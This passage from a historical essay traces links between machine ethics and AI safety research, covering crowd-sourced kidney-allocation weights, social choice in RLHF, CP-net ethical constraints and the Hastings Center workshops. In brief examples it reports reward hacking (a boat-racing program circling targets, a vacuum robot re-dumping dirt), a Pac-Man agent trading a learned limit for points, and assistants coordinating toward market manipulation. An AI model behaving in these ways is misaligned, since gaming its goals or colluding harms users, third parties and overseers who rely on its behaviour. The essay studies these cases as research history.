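The matching program first ignores these weights and finds the largest number of patients who can get a kidney. Among the solutions that reach this number, it then finds the one with the highest total weight. Suppose that, of the two patients competing for a swap in the blood-type example, one is 30 and has cancer in remission, the other is 70 and healthy, and neither drinks much. The program picks the 30-year-old, whose weight is 0.236, over the 70-year-old, whose weight is 0.070.

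The weights cannot reduce the number of transplants in that round of matching. If one solution saves three patients with weights of 0.003 each and another saves two with weights of 1 each, the totals are 0.009 and 2, but the program still chooses the solution that saves three. The team imposed this rule because no one in the survey had compared saving two people with saving three.

### What happened in the simulations

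The researchers ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching, with and without the weights. Both versions found matches for about 62% of pairs. Without the weights, every type of patient had about the same chance of being matched. With the weights, the program matched the most popular type nearly twice as often as the least popular.

Almost all of this effect fell on pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. A type O patient can only take a type O kidney, and a type AB donor can only give to a type AB patient. Other pairs had good chances of a match however ties were broken. Tie-breaking could therefore matter a great deal to a patient with type O blood.

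A Bradley-Terry weight of 1 against 0.236 means that people usually prefer the first patient, but it does not follow that saving that patient is four times as important. The team therefore tried weights that kept the same order but ran in tiny steps from 1 down to 0.993, and the results were almost the same. This answers the worry that the Bradley-Terry numbers have no moral meaning, but it makes the order of the patients more important, and that order came entirely from the survey.

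### Objections to crowd-sourced moral weights

Freedman and her co-authors did not think people on Mechanical Turk should decide who gets a kidney, and they advised against using their weights in a real exchange. The participants may not be representative of the public, and they had no advice on what cancer in remission means for a patient's prospects. The researchers' aim was to show that the method works, and they said that a real version would need patients, donors, surgeons and hospital staff to take part. They also pointed out that expertise has limits, since medical training does not seem especially helpful for judging how much it matters that a patient has small children.

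Survey respondents can also be prejudiced, so the team left out attributes that most people reject as grounds for allocating kidneys. Their program could not learn to discriminate by race because the patient descriptions never mentioned it. They admitted that subtler bias could remain, since an attribute that people accept may be a proxy for one they reject.

A single set of weights also hides disagreement among respondents. Some preferred a heavy drinker to the patient who came top overall, but the program will never break a tie that way. Freedman (2020), in *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, tried to account for this with the same survey data. She estimated how much people's views varied and had the program draw a new set of weights from that range each time a pair joined the pool. Then she checked how highly each recipient ranked, from 1 (best) to 8, according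 to the weights drawn for the donor's pair. The median rank was 3.24 with varying weights, 3.66 with the original weights, and 4.06 with no priorities.

The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because her program optimized for the same randomly drawn weights that she used to score it. The better argument for her method is that it lets minority views sometimes decide a case. But a patient's chances then depend partly on which opinion the program randomly draws, and some patients would find this harder to accept than a fixed rule.

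The most serious objection is that people may not have stable views to measure. Kyle Boerstler, Schaich Borg, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and others showed people some of the same pairs of kidney patients in several sessions. Enough answers changed that the researchers warned, in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), that a system built on such surveys might not match people's values. The Bradley-Terry model treats a changed answer as random noise around a fixed preference, so it gives a precise weight even when the person is undecided and has no fixed preference to measure.

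Researchers have since tried to learn why people choose as they do. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), interviewers asked people which facts about a patient mattered to them. They then gave each person a hard choice in which two of those facts supported opposite answers, and asked for reasons. Two later papers that cite the Duke group, *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) and *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026), deal with indecision and with the limits of asking people to choose between two options. This research was still about how to model moral judgement, not how to control a very capable machine.

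### OpenAI's grant to Duke

The Duke group later received funding from OpenAI. In November 2024, TechCrunch's *OpenAI is funding research into ‘AI morality’* reported that OpenAI's non-profit arm had disclosed a grant to Duke in a tax filing. An OpenAI spokesperson said the grant was part of a three-year, $1 million award for work on "making moral AI". The award was five times what FLI gave Conitzer. According to eWeek, Sinnott-Armstrong led the project with Schaich Borg, and it aimed to develop algorithms that predict people's moral judgements. The team had described this approach in 2017.

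TechCrunch reported that the grant would end in 2025, but Duke University's *Making Moral AI* record gives the dates as July 2022 to June 2026. Sinnott-Armstrong told TechCrunch that he could not talk about the work, so it is hard to tell whether OpenAI's own safety researchers had any part in it. The public evidence shows that an AI company paid machine ethicists to continue their research, but not that the grant paid them to work with safety researchers.

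### Freedman's move to Berkeley

Freedman's career is the strongest evidence that the Duke project connected the two fields. In 2019 she started a PhD with Stuart Russell at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, his AI safety group at Berkeley. She continued to work on kidney allocation there, and her 2020 paper on disagreement, which she presented at an AI safety workshop, used data from the Duke team. When the original study came out in a journal that year, Freedman and her colleagues listed both "Moral AI" and "Human-compatible AI" as keywords.

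Her later research examined how AI systems learn goals from people, a central topic in AI safety, and what happens when a system has the wrong model of how people choose. In a 2024 talk at Stanford, described in CHAI's *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback and Active Teacher Selection (RLHF and ATS)* (2024), she discussed the problems that arise when feedback comes from many people. A version of this had come up in her kidney study, where 289 people disagreed about who should get a transplant.

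Freedman was already interested in both AI safety and machine ethics when she joined the Duke lab, however, and the project gave her a way to work on the latter. According to her CV, she had spent 2015–16 at Oxford, where she co-founded a student society on existential risk, meaning threats to humanity's survival.

### Social choice and chatbots

In 2024 Conitzer, Freedman, Russell and nine other researchers, some of them philosophers, published *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, which grew out of a workshop in Berkeley in December 2023. They argued that AI companies needed social choice theory, the mathematical study of combining many people's preferences into one decision.

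Companies commonly train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to score answers from those comparisons, and the chatbot is trained to get high scores. This resembles the kidney study, with answers in place of patients. The method treats everyone's choices as reflecting one underlying standard. When people disagree, training combines their views in a way that nobody chose.

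The same rankings can justify different choices, depending on the voting rule. In one of the paper's examples, 23 people rank three options. Four choose the order ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count, a common voting rule, gives two points for each first place and one for each second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20. Another rule, instant runoff, first eliminates C, which has the fewest first places with six. A then beats B by 12 votes to 11. A third rule makes B the winner.

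Some standard training methods implicitly use the Borda count. The researchers pointed out that this rule has a serious flaw for chatbots, because adding an answer nearly identical to an existing one can change which answer wins. They proposed having a group of people rank the answers and combining the rankings by a rule that the developers choose openly. They also suggested treating ethical principles as voters, each with its own ranking of the answers. This suggestion comes closest to the explicit duties that the Andersons gave their reminder system.

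The 2024 paper clearly counts as joint work. The kidney study is one of its sources, and its authors include the leader of the Duke project, a former member of his lab and one of the best-known researchers in AI safety. Others have continued this line of research, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys the results. But nine years after Conitzer won his grant, the 2024 paper still described the research communities it drew on, mainly social choice and AI alignment, as "so far mostly disjoint".

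The Duke project therefore only just meets the test for a lasting connection. It led to a joint paper and one researcher who worked in both fields, but neither the FLI grant nor, as far as is known, the OpenAI grant paid both groups to work together, and the 2023 workshop was much less than a shared institution. The connection also involves only a small part of the original plan. Safety researchers took up the problem of combining conflicting preferences, which matters to anyone who trains a chatbot on human feedback. They found less use for the project's main contribution to machine ethics, its attempt to teach machines about rights, roles, promises and motives.

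## Francesca Rossi's project on ethical limits to preferences

The Duke group derived its moral weights from people's choices. Francesca Rossi, a computer scientist at the University of Padova, instead distinguished what people want from what is right, and asked what a machine should do when the two conflict. In 2015 FLI awarded her $275,000, the largest of its four machine ethics grants, for a project called "Safety Constraints and Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Making Systems".

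Rossi expected people and machines to make many decisions together, for example in cars and hospitals. Groups usually make decisions by combining everyone's preferences with a voting rule. In the project abstract, which Kumar (2016) reproduced in *AI Researcher Francesca Rossi*, she proposed to replace this method with a "fusion" that would also keep the result consistent with safety constraints, moral values and ethical principles.

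In a presentation with the same title as the project, Rossi (2017) listed four partners: Joshua Greene, a Harvard psychologist who studies moral judgement; John Tasioulas, a philosopher at King's College London; Brent Venable, a computer scientist at Tulane University; and Brian Williams, who worked on space robotics at MIT. The project also took on six students and junior researchers, including doctoral students in law and psychology. The team had a wider mix of disciplines than the one at Duke, but none of its five leaders came from AI safety.

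### The 2016 programme paper

The five leaders set out their plan in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems* (Greene, Rossi and colleagues, 2016). The paper won a prize for visionary ideas at that year's AAAI conference, as Wright (2016) reported on the blog of the prize's sponsor, the Computing Community Consortium.

Greene and colleagues began with why the main ethical theories are hard to program. A rule such as "don't lie" runs into the grounding problem that Weld had named. A machine that weighs consequences has to represent all the actions open to it, and one that imitates a virtuous person has to recognise what kind of situation it is in. They concluded that all three approaches seem to require something like general intelligence. If they were right, a full solution to machine ethics would need the kind of machine that safety researchers were worried about.

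As a more modest start, they suggested a version of the hybrid approach modelled on the brain. Most people feel torn when asked whether it is acceptable to push someone off a footbridge to save five people, because one part of the brain reacts against the killing while another counts the lives. A third part seems to determine how much weight each response gets. A machine could likewise start with simple rules and rough cost-benefit calculations, and learn when to rely on each.

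They also drew on Aristotle's warning that following a rule strictly can have an unacceptable result, and that rules may offer no guidance in a situation nobody foresaw. Aristotle thought a good judge needs the virtue of equity, the ability to correct or supplement the rules in such cases. The team called this a key topic but did not say how to program it.

For the computational work, Rossi and her colleagues planned to use hard constraints, which a system may never break, and soft constraints, which it may override if the overall outcome is good enough. Since a system can rarely be certain what its actions will cause, they also planned to cap the probability of breaking an ethical law. They used CP-nets to represent preferences, and these became the centre of the project.

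### A CP-net for the person and another for the ethical code

A CP-net, or conditional preference network, is a graph whose nodes are the features of a decision. An arrow runs from one feature to another if the preference about the second depends on the first. *On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of someone who prefers red wine to white if the meal includes meat, so an arrow runs from the food to the wine. Each preference statement compares outcomes that are otherwise the same. Ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 outcomes, but a CP-net may need only a short table for each feature to represent preferences among them.

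Rossi's team used one CP-net to represent a person's preferences and another to represent the priorities of an ethical code. They thought the same format would suit both because an ethical code, like a person's preferences, ranks possible decisions. They could then measure the distance between the two rankings.

In an invented example, a trip in a self-driving car has three features: the route (through a village or around it on a bypass), the speed (fast or slow) and the gap the car leaves when it passes cyclists (wide or narrow). The passenger prefers the village route, which is shorter, and wants to go fast and leave a wide gap. The ethical code ranks the routes and gaps the same way. It also ranks fast above slow on the bypass, but slow above fast in the village, so its CP-net needs an arrow from route to speed.

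If we compare outcomes by route first, then speed, then gap, we get these rankings:

| Place | Passenger | Ethical code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | village, fast, wide | village, slow, wide |
| 2 | village, fast, narrow | village, slow, narrow |
| 3 | village, slow, wide | village, fast, wide |
| 4 | village, slow, narrow | village, fast, narrow |
| 5 | bypass, fast, wide | bypass, fast, wide |
| 6 | bypass, fast, narrow | bypass, fast, narrow |
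| 7 | bypass, slow, wide | bypass, slow, wide |
| 8 | bypass, slow, narrow | bypass, slow, narrow |

Eight outcomes make 28 pairs. The two rankings disagree about four of these pairs, because each of the two fast village trips swaps order with each of the two slow ones. The distance between the rankings is 4 ÷ 28, or about 0.14, on a scale from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite ones.

A program can compute this number without writing out the rankings. With *m* features, each table entry that differs adds 2^(*f* + *m* − 1 − *p*) to the count, where *f* is the number of features that come later in the order and *p* is the number of features that the preference depends on. Here *m* is 3, one feature comes after speed, and the preference over speed depends on one feature, so the entry adds 2^(1 + 3 − 1 − 1) = 4.

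The rankings in the table order some pairs of trips that the CP-nets leave unordered. The passenger's CP-net does not rank a slow trip through the village against a fast one on the bypass, because the first is better on route and the second on speed. An exact measure has to leave such pairs unordered. It adds 1 for each pair that the two CP-nets order in opposite ways and, in the team's experiments, 0.5 for each pair that only one of them orders. It then divides the total by the number of pairs that at least one of them orders. In the example, this gives (2 + 5 × 0.5) ÷ 23, or about 0.20.

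The exact measure quickly becomes impractical as the number of features grows. With nine features, it took about 33 seconds for each pair of CP-nets, while the approximation took 27 milliseconds. When Loreggia and colleagues checked which of two CP-nets was closer to a third, the approximation was wrong about 9% of the time. They had no real data and tested it on random CP-nets, so it is unclear how well the result carries over to real ethical codes.

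The order of the features causes a more serious problem. Suppose the passenger and the code disagree only about the gap for cyclists. The distance is 4 ÷ 28, or 0.14, if the gap comes last in the order and 16 ÷ 28, or 0.57, if it comes first. Either order is allowed because the gap does not depend on the other features, so the designer's choice changes how much cyclists matter. Loreggia and colleagues noted that the distance depends on the order and offered a second approximation that does not need one. It made more mistakes, about 13%, and it still weights a disagreement by the shape of the graph, without accounting for the harm at stake.

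In *Building Ethically Bounded AI*, Rossi and Mattei (2018) explained how a system would use the distance. If it is below a threshold, the system follows the person's preferences. Otherwise, the system works down the person's ranking until it finds a decision that is close enough to the ethical code, according to a second threshold. Suppose the first threshold is 0.1 and, for simplicity, "close enough" means among the code's top two. The distance of 0.14 is above the first threshold, so the car looks for a compromise. The passenger's first two choices rank only third and fourth in the code, so the car takes the passenger's third choice and drives slowly through the village with a wide gap. With a first threshold of 0.2, it would have driven fast.

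*Preferences and Ethical Principles in Decision Making* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) reports experiments in which following the ethical principles did not make decisions significantly worse by the person's own standards. This result is encouraging for mild conflicts but less informative about someone who wants what the principles most strongly oppose, because no decision will then be close to both the person's preferences and the principles.

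### Teaching Pac-Man not to eat ghosts

Rossi moved to IBM while on leave from Padova. Her IBM colleagues tried a different method, having a machine learn ethical limits from examples. In an early version, parents showed a film recommender which films their children could watch. *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to a task with many steps, the video game Pac-Man.

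Pac-Man moves round a maze eating dots and avoiding ghosts. If he eats one of two special capsules, he can also eat ghosts for a short time. In the researchers' version, the agent earned 10 points for a dot, 200 for a ghost and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 500 for getting caught and 1 for each step. They chose eating ghosts as the behaviour the agent should avoid, so an agent that behaved well could score at most 1,370 points, compared with 2,170 for one that ate ghosts.

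The system had three parts:

- **A policy for scoring points.** The agent learned this by playing the ordinary game. It averaged 1,676 points over 100 games.
- **A policy for obeying the limit.** The agent got 100 example games in which the player avoided ghosts, and used IRL to infer what that player was after. It then trained on the inferred goal. This policy averaged 1,269 points and ate only 0.03 ghosts per game.
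- **An orchestrator.** This program chose one of the two policies at every step. A number called λ, which the user sets between 0 and 1, fixed how much the limit counted against the score.

The orchestrator learned to use the cautious policy whenever Pac-Man could eat a ghost and the point-scoring policy the rest of the time. The researchers kept the two policies separate mainly so that an observer could see which one was in control at any moment. The switching is less surprising given that the orchestrator's only input about the game was the distance to the nearest ghost that Pac-Man could eat.

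The agent ate many ghosts when λ was 0.215 or lower, and almost none when it was above 0.22. A rough calculation explains the drop. On the researchers' scale, eating a ghost gained 200 points and carried an inferred penalty of about 930, so the total, 200 × (1 − λ) − 930 × λ, turns negative when λ passes 0.18. The actual threshold was a little higher, probably because the orchestrator also counted expected future rewards. The agent would therefore break the limit if the gain in points was large enough, which makes the limit closer to the soft constraints in the programme paper than to the hard ones.

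The experiment shows that a machine can learn a limit that nobody has stated to it, but the researchers had written that limit into the program that produced the example games. They had no human players, so they used a program that lost 1,000 points for every ghost it ate and made a random move 3% of the time. They also told the learning program which four things might matter, including the number of ghosts eaten, so it only had to find the right weights.

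The agent combined a learned limit with a stated goal, the score, but it did not also have to follow a stated limit. That same year, Rossi and Mattei listed combining written rules with learned behaviour as an open problem. A driving system would face this problem constantly, because speed limits are written down but courtesy to cyclists mostly is not.

Machine ethicists have since tried the same game with written rules. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), researchers called it "Vegan Pac-Man" and replaced the ban on eating ghosts with a more complex set of norms requiring Pac-Man to be benevolent. The agent behaved in the same way. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, a 2024 review by Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, includes the experiment among its sources.

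Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, approved of the agent having a goal besides behaving well, but did not think its behaviour could be called moral. The goal it inferred from the examples mixed avoiding ghosts with winning the game, so there was no separate moral standard by which to judge its behaviour. This is a fair criticism of the word "ethical", although it need not matter to an engineer who only wants Pac-Man to leave the ghosts alone.

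### Who chooses the ethical ranking

The main objection to the project is that somebody still has to write the ethical code. A CP-net can represent the view that slow driving is better in villages, but it cannot justify it. Rossi and Mattei raised this problem themselves, pointing out that cultures disagree about ethics and that ethical principles change over time. They also asked whether human values suit machines, since machines can do things people cannot and lack feelings such as guilt and empathy that help people behave well.

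They replied that scientific associations such as AAAI should bring AI researchers together with social scientists, economists, consumer groups, policymakers and the people the systems affect. This is sensible, but it leaves open how to settle their disagreements. As well as the code, they would have to discuss the order of the features, the two thresholds and λ, which look like technical settings but can all change what the machine does. The best defence of the method is that people can read a CP-net and argue with each line.

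### Later research and contact with AI safety

Rossi and her colleagues kept working on the subject. *CPMetric* (2018) trained a neural network to estimate the distance between CP-nets. *Preferences and Ethical Priorities* (Rossi and Loreggia, 2019) linked the problem to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive and slow, deliberate thinking. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022) returned to Aristotle's problem of rules that give bad results, and adapted CP-nets to model when people accept breaking a rule.

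Rossi had more contact with safety researchers than most machine ethicists did. MIRI posted slides on its website in which she explained her idea of merging a CP-net of preferences with a moral one and giving the moral one priority. Her team contributed a chapter to a 2018 book on AI safety. AIES's *Sessions (Preliminary)*, the programme of the first AI, Ethics, and Society conference, lists their paper in the same session as one by Ryan Carey on whether machines that learn human preferences will accept correction. According to CERN's profile *Rossi, Francesca*, she also joined FLI's scientific advisory board.

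None of this shows that safety researchers used Rossi's methods. There is clearer evidence that safety research influenced her work. Rossi and Mattei justified their work with examples that DeepMind researchers had collected of machines exploiting badly specified goals, such as a boat-racing program that went in circles hitting the same targets instead of finishing the race. But in a CP-net, as in the Pac-Man experiment, the designers choose the relevant features in advance. The boat program's designers had not thought of circling, so they would probably have left it out.

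## The Hastings Center workshops, 2016 to 2018

No safety researcher had helped lead Rossi's project. Wendell Wallach, who had noticed in Puerto Rico how few participants worked on machine ethics, thought machine ethicists and safety researchers first needed to meet. He recalled in *Control and Responsible Innovation of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the transcript of a Carnegie Council public event, that a conversation with Stuart Russell led to a plan for three workshops at The Hastings Center in Garrison, New York. The project was the period's most explicit attempt to connect machine ethics and AI safety.

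### What the organisers promised

Wallach wrote the proposal with Russell and Bart Selman. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, joined as a fourth co-chair to add expertise in the governance of new technologies. Wallach made the case for the project in *Robot Morals and Human Ethics*, the abstract of a talk he gave to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in February 2016. He argued that AI researchers and scholars in neighbouring fields seldom knew much about one another's work, so they missed chances to collaborate and often repeated what others had done.

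Machine ethics was only one of about eight neighbouring fields on his list, which also included social robotics, risk analysis, robot law and resilience engineering. Machine ethicists and safety researchers would therefore have to share two days with lawyers, accident specialists and diplomats.

FLI awarded the project $180,000, about 40% of what it spent on events and training in that round. The Future of Life Institute's *Control and Responsible Innovation in the Development of Autonomous Machines* lists what the organisers promised in return:

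- joint research projects and an outline of a comprehensive plan for keeping autonomous systems beneficial
- a special report of the Center's journal, the *Hastings Center Report*, and a dedicated issue of a scholarly journal
- a short version in a science or engineering journal
- two public symposia, one of them webcast

### Dates and participants

The first workshop almost certainly took place in April 2016. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Wendell Wallach*, gives the dates as 24 to 26 April, and Russell's essay in the project's final report and Wallach's slides for a talk at FLI's 2017 Asilomar conference also give April 2016. Wallach wrote in his introduction to the final report that the workshops began in the fall of 2015, but that was probably when the organisers began their preparations, since FLI had announced its grants that July. They scheduled the second workshop for 30 October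 to 1 November 2016 and held the third in spring 2018. Each workshop lasted two days and had 20 to 25 participants.

The report ends with a list of 50 names. The machine ethicists include Colin Allen, Ron Arkin, Selmer Bringsjord, and the philosophers John Sullins of Sonoma State University and Shannon Vallor of Santa Clara University. The safety researchers include Russell and his doctoral student Dylan Hadfield-Menell; Andrew Critch, also at Berkeley; Nate Soares, the head of MIRI; and Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy is also listed, as are Vincent Conitzer, Francesca Rossi and Daniel Weld, who held three of FLI's four machine ethics grants.

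The workshops included main figures from both machine ethics and AI safety, whereas AAAI's 2009 panel on the future of AI had included none. James Moor, the Andersons, Steve Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky were among those still missing. Wallach also brought in the kinds of people he thought had been missing in Puerto Rico, such as David Woods, who studies how people and complex systems work together. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the philosopher David Chalmers and Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, also attended.

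The list doesn't show who attended which workshop, so it is impossible to say whether Soares and Bringsjord were ever at the same one. But few people can have attended more than once. The workshop in April 2016 had 25 participants, so the three together had at most 75 places. With 50 people on the list, that leaves at most 25 return visits. Rossi and the diplomat Anja Kaspersen attended all three workshops, which accounts for four of these visits, and the four co-chairs would account for another eight if they also attended all three. In that case, at least 31 of the other 44 participants came only once. Two days was enough time for them to become aware of another field, but very little time to start a research project with someone from it.

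### The two workshops in 2016

At the April 2016 workshop, the participants mainly explained their work to one another. Some wanted to program moral considerations into AI, some were more interested in how AI changes society, and some studied how engineers' biases and conflicts of interest affect what they build. The participants also included representatives of the US Office of Naval Research, the World Economic Forum and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association that sets technical standards.

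Wallach admitted that people could share only the key ideas of each field, and that non-specialists had trouble following the technical problems. He told Kumar that he had not been looking for concrete proposals at this stage. He mainly wanted people to see that others were working on similar projects, and he suspected that the most valuable results would be hard to quantify.

The autumn workshop was closer to the project's central aim, because Wallach and his co-chairs built it around value alignment and machine ethics. They invited mostly scientists, including some who had never worked on the problem, hoping they would take it up. Wallach described a tension between participants who thought the problem was solvable and others who doubted it. He thought philosophers and social scientists tended to exaggerate the difficulties and computer scientists to underestimate them.

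To illustrate what the two sides could offer each other, he imagined a machine whose goals depend on 100,000 considerations. He thought AI researchers might come up with 50,000 or 60,000 by themselves, and would then need people who had thought harder about applied ethics to supply the rest. This assumes that ethicists would add to the same list. Some ethicists doubted that a machine could represent ethics as a list of weighted preferences, and that disagreement continued through all three workshops.

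At one of the workshops, Russell asked the participants whether they would want work on the safety of superintelligence to begin now even if it had only a 10% chance of arriving within fifty years. Everyone present, including the sceptics, accepted that they should take the possibility seriously, but they did not settle how seriously or how much money it deserved. Some of those most worried about AGI still doubted that research on present-day systems would help.

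### The digital assistant

In spring 2018 the organisers tried a case study. Rossi recalled that the group spent almost a full day on the next generation of personal digital assistants like Apple's Siri.

Digital assistants could already book a restaurant table or a plane ticket. The participants imagined one that learned all its user's preferences and acted on them unprompted, and asked how to stop it from doing something illegal or immoral. They then imagined assistants that dealt with one another, at first to schedule meetings and later to coordinate share purchases in a way that came close to market manipulation. This raised a problem for both machine ethics and AI safety, because perfect alignment with the user would not prevent an assistant from benefiting the user at other people's expense.

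On the technical side, Russell said that an assistant would start without information about its user's preferences, so it would have to infer them from its dealings with that user and with similar people. It would also have to treat a command as evidence of what the user wants, and weigh the harm of a mistake against the inconvenience of asking.

Suppose an assistant is 90% sure its user wants a certain flight, a wrong booking would cost $300, and an interruption is as bad for the user as losing $2. Booking without asking has an expected cost of 0.1 × $300, or $30, so the assistant should ask. If it is equally sure about a restaurant table that costs $5 to cancel, the expected cost is $0.50, so it should book without asking.

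The harder part was deciding how the assistant should treat people other than its user. Russell wanted it to be unable to steal, and he did not want it to constantly pester others for its user's benefit. Machine ethicists had spent years working on such duties.

Russell hoped that examples like this would convince other AI researchers to adopt cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), his group's model of a machine that pursues a human's preferences without knowing for certain what they are. He called the assistant a potential project, but there is no sign that a team of ethicists and AI researchers went on to build it.

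### Topics the group set aside

The participants agreed not to spend much time on unemployment caused by technology, lethal autonomous weapons or purely legal questions. Many of them had expertise in these subjects, but they thought other groups were giving them more attention.

That was a sensible way to use two days, but it meant missing a debate about weapons, which people in both fields had worked on. Arkin had designed ethical controls for armed robots. Russell had told an audience at the Carnegie Council, an institute for ethics in international affairs, that he wanted AAAI to adopt a rule against machines that can decide to kill humans. A debate between the two would have been about something engineers could already build, and it would have tested whether a machine that follows moral rules is safe enough to use.

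### What the project delivered

The organisers presented their recommendations publicly on 4 December 2018 at the Carnegie Council in New York, with a live webcast, and at Yale. Three participants had spoken at a public event in New York in December 2016.

The proposal included a special report and a dedicated journal issue, but there is no sign that either appeared. The Hastings Center's *Policy Recommendations* links instead to a "draft final report", whose pages are still marked DRAFT. The draft refers readers to a Section 8 but has only six sections, and the wrong starting date may be another uncorrected mistake.

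The closest thing to the promised short version is Wallach and Marchant's *Toward the agile and comprehensive international governance of AI and robotics* (2019), an article in an IEEE journal. They had published the core of its proposal in 2015, before the workshops began, so it is weak evidence of what the meetings added.

No joint research project between machine ethicists and safety researchers appears to have come out of the workshops. A later book chapter, *Moral machines* (2020), is about value alignment, but Wallach and Vallor, who wrote it, both come from the ethics side. Conitzer and Russell, both listed as participants, wrote a paper together in 2024, but it grew out of a different workshop in Berkeley. Funding may partly explain the lack of joint research, since the grant paid for meetings and participants who wanted to work together afterwards would have had to find other money.

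The project produced three recommendations rather than a comprehensive plan. One was that universities should train people in AI, social science and philosophy together, and that foundations and governments should pay for research centres where they could work. Wallach observed that universities praise interdisciplinary research but seldom reward it, so it often falls to older scholars with secure jobs. The organisers had invited a few promising younger researchers, but he called this a symbolic response and wrote that workshops were not sufficient.

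Another recommendation was to study AI sector by sector, beginning with health care. Existing groups had divided the subject by topic, such as fairness or safety, and Wallach thought this could miss problems specific to hospitals and leave out nurses and patients. The project's organisers put most of their later effort into the remaining recommendation, an international congress.

### The congress on AI governance

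Wallach and Marchant had been developing a new model of technology governance since 2013. They wanted a "governance coordinating committee" that would monitor a technology, point out gaps in its oversight and suggest ways to fill them. Marchant compared it to the conductor of an orchestra, since it would coordinate existing organisations without replacing them. It would turn to legislation only where technical solutions, company procedures and voluntary standards were not enough.

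Nearly everyone at the April 2016 workshop agreed to work on a pilot. By spring 2018 a pilot in one country no longer seemed adequate, and Wallach proposed an International Congress for the Governance of AI, to meet in 2020 or 2021. The other participants thought this was too slow and voted unanimously to hold it within a year if possible. In September 2018, 70 people from companies, the United Nations and other organisations met in New York and endorsed holding the congress in November 2019.

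They missed that date, and Wallach's original timetable turned out to be more realistic than the one the workshop preferred. According to the City of Prague's *Prague co-organises ICGAI Congress*, the congress was then scheduled for 16 to 18 April 2020 in the city's National Museum, with up to 450 participants. The organisers cancelled it six weeks beforehand because of the pandemic. They held two online sessions in spring 2021 instead, one on cooperation between existing governance initiatives and the other on including more people in them.

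The 2018 report had recommended that the congress start a new international mechanism to monitor AI. By 2021 this had only reached the stage of a proposal, for a Global Governance Network for AI. The congress's organisers explain on the ICGAI website that other international initiatives had entered the field in the meantime, and that they had never expected the congress itself to govern AI.

The congress kept some of the participants in touch. Russell, Rossi, Marchant and David Roscoe, who chaired The Hastings Center's advisory council, advised the group that Wallach and Kaspersen had set up to organise it. But they were now working on how institutions should oversee AI. In their model of governance, machine ethics and value alignment were two technical tools among many, so the congress was unlikely to produce joint research on either.

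### How much credit the workshops deserve

Wallach's report credits the workshops with a "seminal role in catalyzing" a worldwide community of researchers on AI safety and ethics, and calls this the project's major output. The claim comes from the organisers. At the Carnegie Council, Selman and Rossi also praised the workshops, but Selman was a co-chair and Rossi had attended all three.

Most of the report's evidence is about careers. Rossi helped to found a conference on AI, ethics and society, and John Havens led IEEE's initiative on ethical design. Havens wrote that he learned a great deal at the April 2016 workshop and met people there who contributed to IEEE's work, including Kaspersen and LeCun. The workshop helped him, but he had his IEEE post by then, and Rossi had already been in Puerto Rico and joined IBM. AI was also attracting far more attention in these years, with or without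 the workshops. Wallach conceded that nobody could measure their influence and that histories of the subject might not mention them.

Russell said that his Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley came about partly because some people at the workshop had connections to foundations that then supported it. Open Philanthropy made its major gift to set up the centre shortly after the April 2016 meeting. It had already helped to pay for FLI's grants, which included one to Russell, so it may well have funded him without the workshop. The money went to a centre for AI safety, and the machine ethicists got nothing comparable.

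Roscoe's account of the meetings is less flattering. In an essay for the report, he described himself as the only layperson in the room and wrote of "discernible tension" between insiders (technology executives, engineers and computer scientists) and outsiders (bioethicists, lawyers, economists, psychologists and civic advocates). The two groups were respectful and taught one another a good deal. But he also noticed a nagging worry that collaboration might fall short and leave the outsiders little choice but to trust the insiders to decide well for everyone. His reservations are more believable than the praise because he had an official role at the Center and no obvious reason to play down its project.

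His dividing line differs from the one between machine ethics and AI safety. Arkin and Bringsjord build systems, so they belong with Russell among the insiders, while Allen and Vallor belong with the lawyers and bioethicists. Some of the distance between the two fields may therefore have come from an ordinary division between people who make a technology and people who comment on it. The participants did little to reduce that division. According to Roscoe, they readily agreed that the AI community should take the lead on safety, bias and transparency, because laws would be too rigid.

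An audience member at the Carnegie Council asked whether AI researchers had opened the door to outsiders or whether outsiders had banged on it. Russell thought it was mostly the researchers, who had realised that their products were starting to affect the real world. He added that Wallach had been like a little conscience standing on their shoulders, and Wallach replied that he had been banging on the door.

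## The dispute at the Hastings workshops over moral reasoning in machines

Two essays in the draft final report of the Hastings project together give the best record of what machine ethicists and safety researchers disagreed about. Shannon Vallor compared the two approaches and gave the ethicists' case against value alignment. Stuart Russell explained the version of value alignment that his group at Berkeley was developing. Wallach wrote in his introduction to the essays that the AI researchers were open to the ethicists but doubted that they had much to offer and thought they made the issues too complicated, while the machine ethicists found the technical proposals naive and too simple.

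Both sides wanted machines that are safe and good for people, but they disagreed about whether such a machine has to reason about right and wrong. Vallor pointed out that a value-aligned machine could be completely amoral in its reasoning, as long as its goals stayed in line with human values. Machine ethicists wanted to build some capacity for moral reasoning into the machine, and many thought this might be the only reliable way to make it safe.

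### Learning what people want

Russell's approach grew out of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function that scores each outcome, and the machine learns to score highly. It is easy to write a bad one. A vacuum robot that earns points for picking up dirt will score highest by repeatedly dumping the dirt and picking it up again. In IRL, the machine instead watches a person, assumes she is acting well by her own standards, and looks for a reward function that would explain her behavior.

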